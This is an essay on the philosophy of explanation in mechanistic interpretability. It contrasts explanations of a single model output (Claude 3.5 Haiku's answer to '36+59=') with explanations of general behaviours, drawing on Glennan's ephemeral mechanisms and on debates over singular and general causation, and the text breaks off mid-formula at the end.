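# Token mechanisms and type mechanisms in explanations of single prompts

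## Explaining one answer and explaining a behavior

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "95". The model learned some procedure for producing sums from training on large amounts of text, without anyone programming in a rule for addition, and its developers cannot simply read that procedure off the finished network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior.

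Two different things here call for explanation. One is an event: the model wrote 95 on this occasion. The other is a behavior, something a model does across many prompts, in this case adding two-digit numbers. An explanation of the event need not explain the behavior. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers considered the possibility that the model had memorized massive addition tables. If it had, a stored entry for 36+59 would fully explain why it wrote 95, and would shed no light on 36+58. The gap runs the other way too, since a correct account of how the model usually adds would not tell anyone why it slipped on one badly formatted sum. (What the researchers found was neither a table of all the sums nor the schoolbook method, but parallel paths that track the rough size of the sum and its last digit.)

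Asking the model how it got an answer does not help much. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. They asked about a single answer, but the model replied with the general method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. When they examined the computation behind the 95 in that same exchange, they found the parallel paths again. They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate route.

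The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a related contrast between local explanations, which justify one output, and global ones, which describe how the whole model works. It places mechanistic interpretability on the global side, but recent methods do not fit this scheme well. Researchers can now trace the computation behind a single output by building a simplified substitute for the model that is exact only for that prompt. The trace records the causal steps that led to the output, so it is a local explanation in mechanistic terms. An explanation of how a model does two-digit addition does not fit well either, because it covers more than one output but far less than the whole model.

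### Types, tokens and text tokens

Philosophers separate the event from the behavior by distinguishing tokens from types. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* introduces the distinction with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types ("remember" and "homework") and four word tokens. The American philosopher C.S. Peirce drew the distinction in 1906, remarking that a printed page holds about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one word "the". For Peirce, a token is a single thing or an event that happens once, while a type can have any number of instances. The distinction also applies to things other than words. Three Honda Civics are three token cars and one type of car, and someone who observes that pain is common after surgery is talking about a type, because no single pain is common.

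Claude writing 95 at a particular moment is a token event. If someone sends the same prompt tomorrow, a second token event of the same type will occur. But the event belongs to many types. It is a case of answering "36+59=", of adding two-digit numbers, of writing a number that ends in 5, and of writing a number. So it makes little sense to ask what we can learn from this event about others of its type until we specify the type.

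The same distinction applies to mechanisms. A token mechanism is a specific set of parts that interact at a particular time and place to bring about one event. A type mechanism is a kind of mechanism, described in general terms, that can have many instances.

People who work on language models use "token" differently, to mean a word, piece of a word or special character that a model reads or writes as one unit. Calling such a unit a text token avoids confusion. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens also applies to text tokens. The equals sign in a model's vocabulary is a type, and the equals sign at the end of "36+59=" is a token, one occurrence of that type.

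### What a mechanism is, and what it is for

Philosophers of science have proposed many definitions of "mechanism" since the 1990s, and most now accept a deliberately minimal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts, also called entities, whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". Organization matters because the parts, in the right arrangement, do together what none of them does alone. A mechanism can be responsible for a phenomenon in two ways. It may produce the phenomenon, as when a causal process ends in an event such as Claude writing 95. It may also underlie a phenomenon in which certain inputs regularly lead to certain outputs, such as Claude's ability to add.

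An influential definition from 2000, by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, required a mechanism to produce *regular* changes. The thin definition drops the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly, which the philosopher Stuart Glennan calls ephemeral mechanisms. This can cause confusion because, as Andersen points out in *A field guide to mechanisms*, the literature uses "mechanism" in two senses. One is tied to patterns that recur under identifiable circumstances, and the other covers any unique causal chain. She argues that claims that hold for one sense can fail for the other, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. A researcher who reports having found "the mechanism" behind Claude's 95 could mean either. A correct trace of one prompt is enough for the permissive sense, but the stricter sense also requires some evidence that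 the pattern recurs.

A general description and a particular mechanism can still be closely related. Biologists write "DNA → RNA → protein" as a schema, an abstract description with places to fill in. Adding a specific sequence of bases and the details of how the cell copies and translates them turns the schema into a description of a specific mechanism, which may be a type or a token. Someone who starts with a single instance has to decide which details to remove, and the instance alone doesn't determine which ones.

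All these definitions include the clause "for a phenomenon" because one cannot identify a mechanism without first saying what it does, a principle that some philosophers call Glennan's Law. A mechanism includes only what is relevant to its phenomenon. An engine's intake valve is part of the mechanism that drives the engine. It may also be part of the mechanism that makes the engine noisy, but someone studying the noise will attend to different properties of the valve, and to different neighboring parts, than someone studying the power.

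Which parts of the model explain its sum also depends on the question. If the question is why the model wrote 95 and not 94, the parts that compute the last digit are central to the answer. If the question is why it wrote 95 and not 25, the parts that track rough size matter more. Why it wrote digits and not the words "ninety-five" presumably depends on parts that register the format of the prompt and have nothing to do with addition. All of these questions are about the same token event. "How does the model add?" is about a different phenomenon, so one should not assume that it has the same mechanism as any of them.

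Investigators choose the question according to their interests, but the causal facts determine the answer, so they are not free to find whatever mechanism they like. The phenomenon also has to be real, and investigators often find that they described it badly at the start and have to revise the description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the point to neural networks. They criticize the hope of finding the one true way to divide a network into parts, and propose to judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That seems right, but it makes stating the purpose more important. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to determine what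 kind of organization the explanation must capture. "Addition" does not obviously meet that standard. It might mean only sums in the format "calc: a+b=", or it might include the sums a model works out when it continues a column of figures.

### The working parts of a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer turns each text token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output without overwriting what is already there, so a late layer can directly read what a much earlier layer wrote.

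The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions. The answer to "36+59=" has to come after the equals sign, so information about 36 and about 59 must reach that position, and attention carries it there. For every position, attention computes from the prompt itself how much to draw on each earlier position. The other component, the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on one position at a time. It consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which computes

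a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are numbers the neuron reads from the stream and f is a fixed function that, roughly speaking, keeps the neuron quiet unless the sum is large enough. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every text token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each one is to come next.

The w's in the formula are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The x's and the a are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. The weights can't simply be equated with the type mechanism, or the activations on one prompt with the token mechanism. The weights serve everything the model does, and a list of them doesn't show which ones matter for addition. The activations on one prompt show only which parts the model used for that prompt, and a neuron that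 is inactive on 36+59 could be essential to 36+58.

Neurons also make poor parts for an explanation. Most respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-describe the model's activity in terms of features, which are learned units that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "Dallas" or a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues used a set of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only around a hundred are active per text token, according to the companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" sometimes means the unit inside the model and sometimes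 the thing in the world that the unit stands for. Here it means the unit, which is what has causes and effects inside the network.

Features that act on one another form a circuit, but the literature uses the term in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues use it for the processes by which features interact to produce a model's outputs, and they mostly study these one prompt at a time. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation that is sufficient for a target *behavior*. The word therefore covers both the set of features that produced the answer 95 on one prompt and the set of components that lets a model add. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit of the second kind can combine several distinct mechanisms even when it reproduces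 the model's performance well, yet researchers usually assemble a dataset for a task, extract one circuit from it and interpret that circuit as the task's mechanism.

Researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions, in which they deliberately change some internal activation while the model runs and check what else changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their trace contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. When they suppressed those features and switched on features for California, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento" instead. They made the change in the original model, not the simplified substitute, so the result is evidence that Claude itself relied on an intermediate step about the state.

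A successful intervention shows that changing a part changes the outcome, but it may not show what job the part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The brief silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region contributes. Similarly, when researchers disable some of a language model's attention components, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs. An effect measured on one prompt may therefore be larger or smaller on another, even where the part does the same job.

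Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", evidence that a certain mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from among these successes. A trace of "36+59=" is the same kind of evidence. It records which features were active when the model wrote 95 and how they affected one another, and an intervention can confirm that some of them mattered. But the trace alone doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism to add the thousands of other pairs of numbers that nobody traced.

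## Ephemeral mechanisms: Glennan's account of one-off causes

Historians regularly explain one-time events without claiming that the same causes will ever come together again. Stuart Glennan's account of one-off mechanisms grew out of this practice. Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, calls an explanation historical if it describes how a particular event or state of affairs came about. An astronomer's explanation of how the solar system formed is historical in this sense, even though its subject isn't human. An ahistorical explanation leaves out particular times and places to explain something repeatable, such as how stars generate energy or how proteins fold. Historians sometimes give these too, for instance when they look for a general pattern behind many separate events. By this definition, an explanation of why a model wrote "95" is historical, while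 an explanation of how the model adds is ahistorical.

Philosophers had mostly written about ahistorical mechanisms. Their standard examples, such as clocks and synapses, do the same thing repeatedly. Glennan wanted to show that one-off events have mechanisms too. He began with two approaches to single events, Wesley Salmon's theory of causal explanation and the theory of historical narrative, and found the same two gaps in both.

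### Salmon's causal nexus and the chalk on the cue ball

Salmon, an American philosopher of science, was reacting against Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular circumstances. Salmon pointed out that such a deduction can cite something irrelevant. For example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. One can therefore deduce that John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's pills, will not become pregnant, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

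In 1984 Salmon proposed replacing laws with causes. He pictured the world as a causal nexus, a network of processes that cross and change one another. A process is causal if it can carry a mark, which means that a change someone makes to it at one point persists further along. A scuff on a baseball, for example, travels with the ball. A spot of light sweeping along a wall carries no mark, because if someone dims it at one place with a filter, it is bright again at the next. On this view, we explain an event by describing the part of the network that leads up to it.

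Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, argued that the problem of irrelevance returns. In his example, a pool player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue sets the cue ball moving and leaves a blue spot on it. The ball carries both changes to the collision, so both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the motion helps to explain why the eight ball went in. A description of the network therefore includes the right objects and collisions but doesn't identify the properties that mattered. Salmon had by then replaced marks with conserved quantities in his theory of causal processes. Hitchcock replied that the cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, and that only the linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ended up.

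Salmon conceded the point. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, compared his network to a map of telephone lines, from which one can learn who is connected to whom but nothing about the messages. He now held that an explanation also needs statistical relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B, given background conditions A, if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C).

The blue spot fails this test, because the eight ball is just as likely to go in without it. Probabilities alone are not enough either. Salmon describes a businesswoman who finds freshly brewed coffee at her office on the days when she takes the early bus. The bus does not cause the coffee. Both happen because her secretary has arranged an early meeting.

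Glennan adopts Hitchcock's objection and adds a related one about grain, or how finely one describes the events in the network. Suppose a mole in the CIA betrays a spy to the KGB. The spy's capture depends on the mole passing on the information, not on whether he wrote it down, said it aloud or handed over a flash drive. If he phoned the KGB, the call may well have involved an exchange of conserved quantities, but that description doesn't explain why the spy was caught.

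Narrative history has the same two gaps. A narrative presents earlier events as giving rise to later ones. Hempel thought that a law had to cover each of these connections. Defenders of narrative hold that historians can recognize one event as producing another without appeal to a law. But they still have to explain how historians separate the relevant events from those that merely came earlier, and why narratives shift in scale so much. An account of the Confederate defeat at Gettysburg may go from a commander's state of mind to the movements of an entire corps within a page.

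### Three conditions and a death in Paris

For stable mechanisms, Glennan thinks philosophers had already closed both gaps. They describe the interactions between parts with change-relating generalizations, which specify how a change in a property of one part changes a property of another. These are weaker than laws of nature, because they hold only as long as the underlying machinery works. Glennan's proposal is to keep these generalizations and give up the requirement that the parts form a stable system. He defines an ephemeral mechanism as a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

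1. The interactions between its parts "can be characterized by direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations".
2. The configuration of the parts "may be the product of chance or exogenous factors" (factors from outside the mechanism).
3. The configuration is "short-lived and non-stable", and it is "not an instance of a multiply-realized type".

Here "direct" means that one part acts on another with no other part in between. "Invariant" means, roughly, that the generalization would still hold if someone changed the property in question. A multiply realized type is one with many instances.

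Glennan's main example is the death of the French literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980. Barthes was crossing a Paris street after a lunch with François Mitterrand when a laundry truck hit him. The parts of the mechanism include Barthes, Mitterrand and the other guests, the sidewalks and stoplights along the way, and the truck.

The condition about interactions holds because the truck's collision with the person fits a general pattern. Large vehicles injure the people they hit, and the injuries depend on properties such as the vehicle's momentum and solidity.

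Barthes and the driver were presumably in the same street for unrelated reasons, but Glennan does not require the parts of an ephemeral mechanism to come together by chance. If rival critics had plotted to put the truck there, the mechanism could still have been ephemeral.

The configuration was certainly short-lived. With slightly different timing Barthes would have lived, and he did not regularly have lunch with Mitterrand or get in the way of laundry trucks. Glennan also holds that it was not an instance of a recurring type, remarking that laundry trucks, unlike guillotines, have not regularly killed French citizens.

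That last claim is open to question, because "vehicle hits pedestrian" is a type with many instances. The mechanism counts as unique only under a more detailed description that mentions the lunch or the laundry. Like the model's answer of 95, Barthes's death belongs to many types at once, so whether it meets the third condition depends on how one describes it.

The actual history is also more complicated. Samoyault's biography *Roland Barthes* (2015) reports that Mitterrand was not yet president, although Glennan describes him as president, and that Barthes was walking to the Collège de France to see about a projector for his seminar. A double-parked car partly blocked Barthes's view. The collision broke several bones, but his injuries did not seem serious at first, and he died a month later. His doctors blamed lung complications, noting that his breathing was already poor. Samoyault thinks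 the immediate cause was probably an infection he caught in the hospital. The prosecutor brought no case against the driver.

Glennan's account still holds after these corrections, but the mechanism has to include more. A generalization about vehicles and bodies covers the broken bones, but explaining the death also requires the damaged lungs, the treatment and the infection, along with generalizations about how these affect one another.

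### How one-off arrangements can have reliable parts

The reliable interactions provide a way to identify the relevant properties, which Salmon's network lacked. The injuries would have been different if the truck had had less momentum, but not if the laundry had painted another name on its side. We know this from other encounters between people and vehicles, so we can use general knowledge about pairs of parts to find the relevant properties even in an arrangement that occurs only once. The same reasoning shows that the cue ball's momentum is relevant and its blue spot is not.

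The choice of grain works in a similar way. Glennan asks why we mention the truck and not its bumper, which presumably touched Barthes first. We mention the truck because the bumper moves with the rest of it, and the injuries depend on the momentum of the whole. A loose bumper could not have done as much damage. The generalizations that explain the injuries are about whole vehicles and whole people, so these are the right parts to cite.

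This also makes sense of the shifts of scale in military history. When a general orders a regiment to march, it usually marches. That generalization connects one person's decision with the movement of hundreds of soldiers, so a historian who relies on it has to mention both. It can fail, because messages get garbled and soldiers mutiny, but it is good enough to support the claim that this order moved this regiment. (Whether a singular cause must have a strict law behind it is a separate dispute.)

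Glennan (2014), in *Aspects of Human Historiographic Explanation*, discusses a better documented case than that of Barthes, from the American Civil War. Before the battle of Antietam in September 1862, a Union corporal resting in a field found an envelope containing three cigars wrapped in a sheet of paper. The paper was an order in which the Confederate general Robert E. Lee divided his army into four parts. Nobody could have foreseen the discovery, but what came next was much less surprising. Soldiers passed the order up the chain of command, and staff officers checked that it was genuine. The Union commander, George McClellan, saw its value but, being very cautious, took 18 hours to get his troops moving.

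One of the generalizations in this story is about McClellan alone, which Glennan accepts. McClellan had repeatedly shown the same caution, so it was a stable disposition with some basis in his psychology, and it helps to explain what he did this time. A generalization can therefore be reliable even if it applies to only one individual.

### The same event at two grains

Some events seem to have both a one-off mechanism and a general one. Glennan's example is the stock market crash of 2008. A historian could describe an ephemeral mechanism, explaining the crash through particular decisions, such as the US authorities' refusal to bail out the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the panics that followed. Another historian could say that a speculative bubble burst, as bubbles had done since investors bought shares in the French Mississippi Company in the 1720s. On this account, the crash came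 from a robust mechanism whose parts are buyers, sellers, products and money, and whose workings economists can describe in general terms. Glennan calls such a description a generalized narrative. It still presents events in order, each leading to the next, but it describes how bubbles in general form and burst, and we understand the crash of 2008 by recognizing it as "the same old story".

Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Currie, in *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science*, separates simple narratives, which contain little causal detail and fall under a regularity, from complex ones, which are detailed and don't fall under a regularity. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, discuss Kim Sterelny's robust process explanations, in which the outcome does not depend on what particular individuals decide. One of Sterelny's examples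 is a theory that every empire goes through cycles of chronic instability.

The outbreak of the First World War raises the same issue, but here the two explanations appear to conflict. Historians often say that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the war, but also that the alliances, the arms race and the systems for mobilizing reserves made it practically inevitable. Glennan thinks both can be right. If we describe the outbreak as the start of a conflict on a certain day in a certain place, only an ephemeral mechanism can explain it, but if we describe it as the start of a war between Europe's great powers, it may have been the expected product of a stable system. He presents these as two explanations of the same thing. His principle that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon fits better with saying that they explain two different things about one event.

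But grain does not settle every disagreement. Many historians believe the Allies were more or less certain to win the Second World War once the United States had joined it, because American industry was out of the enemy's reach. Others think the outcome in the Pacific depended on the battle of Midway, and so on the luck and skill of a few pilots. Both sides can agree on the description of what they want to explain, but they disagree about how much could in fact have gone differently without changing the result.

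Glennan's 2014 paper makes this idea more precise with a definition he takes from the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem. An outcome is contingent if small changes in what came before would have changed it significantly. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it lands. If the bowl is upside down, the marble's final position depends heavily on exactly where it lands and how it is spinning. Physics determines the result in both cases, but only the second is contingent. A mechanism is ephemeral to the extent that the organization of its parts is contingent.

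So ephemerality comes in degrees, and it depends partly on how finely the mechanism is described and partly on the facts. This does not fit well with the third condition, which treats a configuration as either an instance of a recurring type or not. The graded version seems more useful, because an investigator can test it by asking which changes to the circumstances would have changed the outcome.

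### Must an explanation show that the outcome was likely?

Glennan tests his account on the case of a graduate student whose mother dies, whose girlfriend leaves him and who fails his exams, all within a short time. The student then takes his own life. We may suppose that these events led to his death, but there is no reliable generalization that students in such circumstances do this, and the outcome still surprises us. Glennan accepts that a narrative fails to explain an outcome to the extent that it fails to show that the outcome was necessary.

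This is a demanding standard, and it brings Glennan closer to Hempel than he might like. Earlier in the paper he notes that critics have been suspicious of Hempel's requirement that an explanation show the event was to be expected, but his own requirement is similar. It is more lenient in allowing a good narrative to show a "likelihood or necessity", and it asks only that the outcome follow once the circumstances have come together. But Hempel's explanations also started from particular circumstances. The main difference is that Hempel's links are supported by laws and Glennan's by generalizations that can break down.

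There are two ways to soften the verdict on the student. First, by Salmon's test, the losses are relevant if they made his death more probable, and it seems reasonable to call that a partial explanation. Glennan's phrase "to the extent" allows for this. Second, as the case of McClellan suggests, someone who knew the student's own dispositions might find a generalization that holds for him but not for students in general. Until someone does, the narrative has a weak link.

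John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, would object from the opposite direction. As Ereshefsky and Turner explain, Beatty thinks that narratives are for outcomes that might not have happened and that we could not have predicted. If so, there would be no reason to tell a narrative that made its outcome look necessary. Ereshefsky and Turner answer that people need narratives because they lack information about the past, and that a narrative can explain a highly probable outcome. The lost order at Antietam shows that one story can include both contingency and reliability. The corporal could easily have sat down somewhere else, but once he had found the envelope, the rest was fairly predictable.

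### Little's crane

The philosopher Daniel Little doubts that a one-off sequence should count as a mechanism. In *Mechanisms, singular and general*, a blog post, he imagines a building crane collapsing in a windstorm. A heavy gust hits the crane, the operator tries to adjust its extension, and small structural failures lead to larger ones until it comes down. Little agrees that each step has a causal explanation, and that these explanations refer to repeatable mechanisms, such as the weakening of a steel frame when it is twisted. But he denies that the steps together form a more complex mechanism, because the whole sequence would have to recur across a range of background conditions to count as one. He does count the sequence in some nuclear accidents, where a valve sticks, the reactor loses coolant and the fuel overheats, as a genuine mechanism of meltdown, because it has occurred in a number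 of plants.

Little and Glennan agree about nearly all the facts of such a case. Both think that the links are repeatable but the sequence is not, and that describing the sequence explains the collapse. They disagree about whether a mechanism has to be regular, and the minimal definition does not require regularity. Glennan can add that the organization of the steps is part of the explanation. The gust and the adjustment brought the crane down because they came a minute apart, and a list of separate cause-effect pairs would leave out this timing.

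Still, Little's restriction helps prevent the mistake Andersen warned of, confusing a recurring pattern with a unique causal chain. Glennan's definition gives no reason to expect the mechanism of this collapse to apply to other cranes. The reliable links in the chain do support a narrower expectation, that twisting another steel frame will weaken it too.

A related worry is that the word "mechanism" becomes too broad to be informative. In *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, Glennan (2017) argues that all mechanisms are particulars, each at its own time and place and none exactly like another. His list of types of mechanism ranges from designed systems to singular processes. A reviewer for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science doesn't think Glennan has emptied the concept of content, but would have liked him to say more about what does *not* count as a mechanism.

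### What historians do that the account may miss

The most detailed criticism comes from Veli Virmajoki, who thinks the approach is essentially right for the most complex historical processes but leaves out many ordinary explanations. Virmajoki (2021), in *Dust in the Wind*, asks why the Red Army was able to push into Finland in the summer of 1944. A good answer is that the Finnish army lacked the resources to fight back hard enough. But a lack of resources is not a thing, so it is hard to see how it could be a part that interacts with other parts. Glennan can account for some absences. He treats McClellan's failure to send in his reserves at Antietam as decisive, and traces it to McClellan's beliefs and caution. But this works because McClellan made a decision, so it is not much help with a shortage that nobody chose.

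Virmajoki also questions the definition, seeing no point in the condition about chance. The condition is only that the configuration *may* be the product of chance, so it rules nothing out. It makes more sense as a comment on how ephemeral mechanisms can differ from stable systems.

Virmajoki's complaint about relevance is more serious. A falling barometer reliably goes with an approaching storm, so we can say that if the reading had dropped, a storm would have come, yet the reading does not cause the storm. To exclude such cases, we must already know which generalizations are causal, so mechanisms cannot explain causal relevance. Glennan can answer that the generalization must be "invariant", a term he ties in 2014 to the philosopher James Woodward's work. If someone pushed the barometer's needle down by hand, no storm would follow, so the generalization is not invariant. This answer handles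 the example, but it concedes part of Virmajoki's point because it explains causal relevance through the idea of changing one thing to see whether another changes.

Ereshefsky and Turner do not discuss Glennan when they make their proposal, but it suggests another omission in his account. They think an explanation is historical when it has a central subject, an entity that persists through the events, and a direction that we can see only in retrospect. A collection of interacting parts need not include such a subject. Glennan does make room for hindsight. He notes that biologists can identify a group of animals as the founders of a new species only long after the group split off, and he thinks an event's later consequences give historians good reason to describe it at one level of detail rather than another. He does not require a central subject, and he has no obvious reason to, since he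 wants to cover every explanation of how a particular event came about.

Virmajoki's last case concerns how one-off and general mechanisms fit together. An air force sends a group of planes to destroy a city. If those planes had not been available, it would have sent others, with the same result at the same time. The actual planes produced the destruction, but the destruction did not depend on them. We can avoid this difficulty by describing the mechanism more coarsely, as a well-equipped force attacking a target. But that mechanism has many instances, and the commanders probably had it in mind when they planned the raid. If so, the raid was not ephemeral by the third condition, even though those planes bombed that city only once.

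Glennan could avoid this result by dropping the claim that an ephemeral mechanism belongs to no recurring type and relying on degrees of ephemerality instead. The raid would then be a unique arrangement under a detailed description and an instance of a standard operation under a coarser one, much like the crash of 2008. This fits his later view that no two mechanisms are exactly alike, since grouping mechanisms into a type then means ignoring some of their differences.

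## Singular and general causal claims

Causal claims, like mechanisms, can be about particular cases or general ones. Glennan's *Singular and General Causal Relations* (2011) uses melting butter as an example. The claim that the heat in his kitchen melted some butter yesterday evening is singular, because it is about particular events. The claim that heating butter melts it is general. Similarly, the claim that the Texas features caused Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "Austin" on one prompt is singular, while the claim that features for a state cause the model to name that state's capital is general.

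Philosophers disagree about whether general causal claims make singular ones true or the other way around. Generalists think the claim that the heat melted the butter yesterday is true because the case falls under a general law or regularity. Singularists think the claim that heat melts butter is true because heat melts butter in individual cases. If generalists are right, we can infer from a single established case of causation that some regularity lies behind it, but if singularists are right, the singular claim could be true even if nothing similar ever happened again.

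### Is there a law behind every cause?

David Hume gave the classic version of generalism. On his view, a collision between two billiard balls causes the second to move because the first ball hit the second, the second moved, and, other things being equal, a ball always starts to move when another hits it. His reasons were mostly about knowledge. He thought that nobody perceives a necessary connection in a single collision, so only repetition can show us which sequences are causal.

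Many singular causes seem to have no such regularity behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives Michael Scriven's example of someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. Reaching for cigarettes does not stain carpets in general. Donald Davidson's answer to such cases, as Hitchcock explains in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (1995), was that if one event caused another, a law covers the two events under *some* description, though we may not know the law or the description. The law behind the stain might be about moving masses and liquids rather than cigarettes.

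This makes Davidson's view hard to refute with examples, but also less useful. A law that covers Claude's writing "Austin" might be about electric currents in a chip. Knowing that such a law exists would not tell anyone how the model handles other questions about capitals.

Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Davidson gave no reason to believe that there is always a law. She thought that David's smoking could cause his lung cancer even if no exceptionless law connected the two. Hitchcock agrees, but points out that a generalist can fall back on statistical laws.

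Anscombe also argued positively for singularism, as Curt Ducasse had before her. Ducasse argued in 1926 that Hume had looked for the wrong thing. When we see two people sitting side by side, we don't see a third item called "besideness", and he thought that we observe causation just as directly. We observe it whenever we see that one change was the only one to occur immediately before another, in its immediate surroundings. This definition involves only a single occasion, so for Ducasse recurrence matters to laws and not to causes. Glennan finds the definition inadequate. One obvious difficulty is that several changes often occur just before an event, and in a language model a great many do.

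Anscombe holds that the core of causation is that an effect comes *from* its causes, as a child comes from its parents, and that regularity does not capture this. Glennan illustrates her point with the myth in which Athena springs from Zeus's head after Hephaestus splits it with an axe. The story is no doubt false, but the lack of a general connection between axe blows and births is not what makes it false.

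Neither argument settles the matter. Davidson accepted that people can know one event caused another without knowing any law. He denied only that causation could exist without a law. Anscombe did not explain what it is for an effect to come from its cause, which is a serious gap when nobody can see the cause, as when a doctor infers an infection from a patient's symptoms.

### A true generalization with no instances

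Singularists still have to explain what general claims mean. Hitchcock considers and rejects several ways of reading "smoking causes lung cancer" as a summary of singular facts about David, Emily and other smokers. The claim can't mean that every smoker gets lung cancer from smoking, because many never get it. It also can't mean only that some smoker got lung cancer from smoking. The runner Jim Fixx died because of his last run, but we don't conclude that jogging causes death.

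Some true general claims have no instances. Eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, although nobody has died that way and probably nobody will. According to Hitchcock, this is possible because a singular causal claim implies that both events happened, while a general one does not imply that anything happened.

Glennan replies that general causal claims are partly about what *would* happen. He analyzes the uranium claim as:

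For every person x, if x were to eat 1 kg of uranium-235, x's eating it would cause x to die.

The general claim that eating a kilogram of uranium causes death can be true even if no one ever eats uranium. A singularist can still say that this claim rests on singular facts, such as the fact that eating a kilogram would kill Emily.

The reply works for uranium but not for smoking, since not everyone who took up smoking would get cancer from it. For such cases a singularist could treat the general claim as a generic, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it. A further question is what makes the claim about Emily true, given that she will never eat uranium. A generalist would point to laws that hold for all bodies, and Glennan would point to Emily's own organs. They would cite much the same physiology but disagree about whether its generality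 helps make the claim true.

General claims about a language model resemble the uranium case, because an account of how the model adds must also cover sums nobody has given it.

### Causes that made their effects less likely

In other cases the general claim and the singular one seem to conflict. Suppose a golfer's putt is rolling straight toward the hole when a squirrel kicks the ball off course, but the ball bounces off an acorn and drops in anyway. Such kicks lower the chance that a putt will go in, so by the usual statistical test they tend to prevent success. Yet this kick was part of how this ball reached the hole. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded in *Two Concepts of Cause* (1984) that we have two concepts of causation. Property causation concerns probabilities in a population, and token causation concerns actual physical connections between events.

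*Do causes raise the chances of effects?* (Beebee, 1998) presents a version of this case as one where philosophers can't agree whether the kick was a cause. Hitchcock retells a story by I. J. Good in which causation is harder to deny. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff, with a 90 percent chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson gets there first and pushes the boulder in a random direction, which cuts the risk to 10 percent, but the boulder still crushes Holmes. Watson's push caused Holmes's death even though pushes of that kind prevent deaths.

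Sober compares the squirrel with a gardener who sprays a healthy plant with defoliant. The spray lowers the plant's chance of surviving, but it survives. The probabilities have the same structure as in the golf case, yet nobody would say that the spraying caused the plant to survive. So probabilities alone do not seem to determine which events were causes. Energy transfer doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the defoliant passed energy to the plant just as the squirrel did to the ball.

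Ellery Eells went further than Sober. He held that general causal claims imply very little about singular ones, and vice versa, and he developed a separate probabilistic theory for each.

Hitchcock thinks that this goes too far. In his view, a causal claim compares the cause with some alternative. Smoking one pack a day promotes lung cancer compared with smoking none, and inhibits it compared with smoking two. The two claims about the boulder may also use different comparisons, which would reconcile them. Watson's push made Holmes safer compared with Moriarty's aimed push, but put him in danger compared with nobody pushing. It takes some argument, though, to show why "nobody pushes" is the right comparison when Moriarty was about to push.

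Sober himself thinks that general claims provide evidence for singular ones. In his part of Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, he imagines that Harry smoked and then had a heart attack. The more difference smoking makes to heart attacks, the better supported is the hypothesis that it caused Harry's. Sober measures the difference by

m = Σᵢ [P(E | C and Bᵢ) − P(E | not-C and Bᵢ)] × P(Bᵢ),

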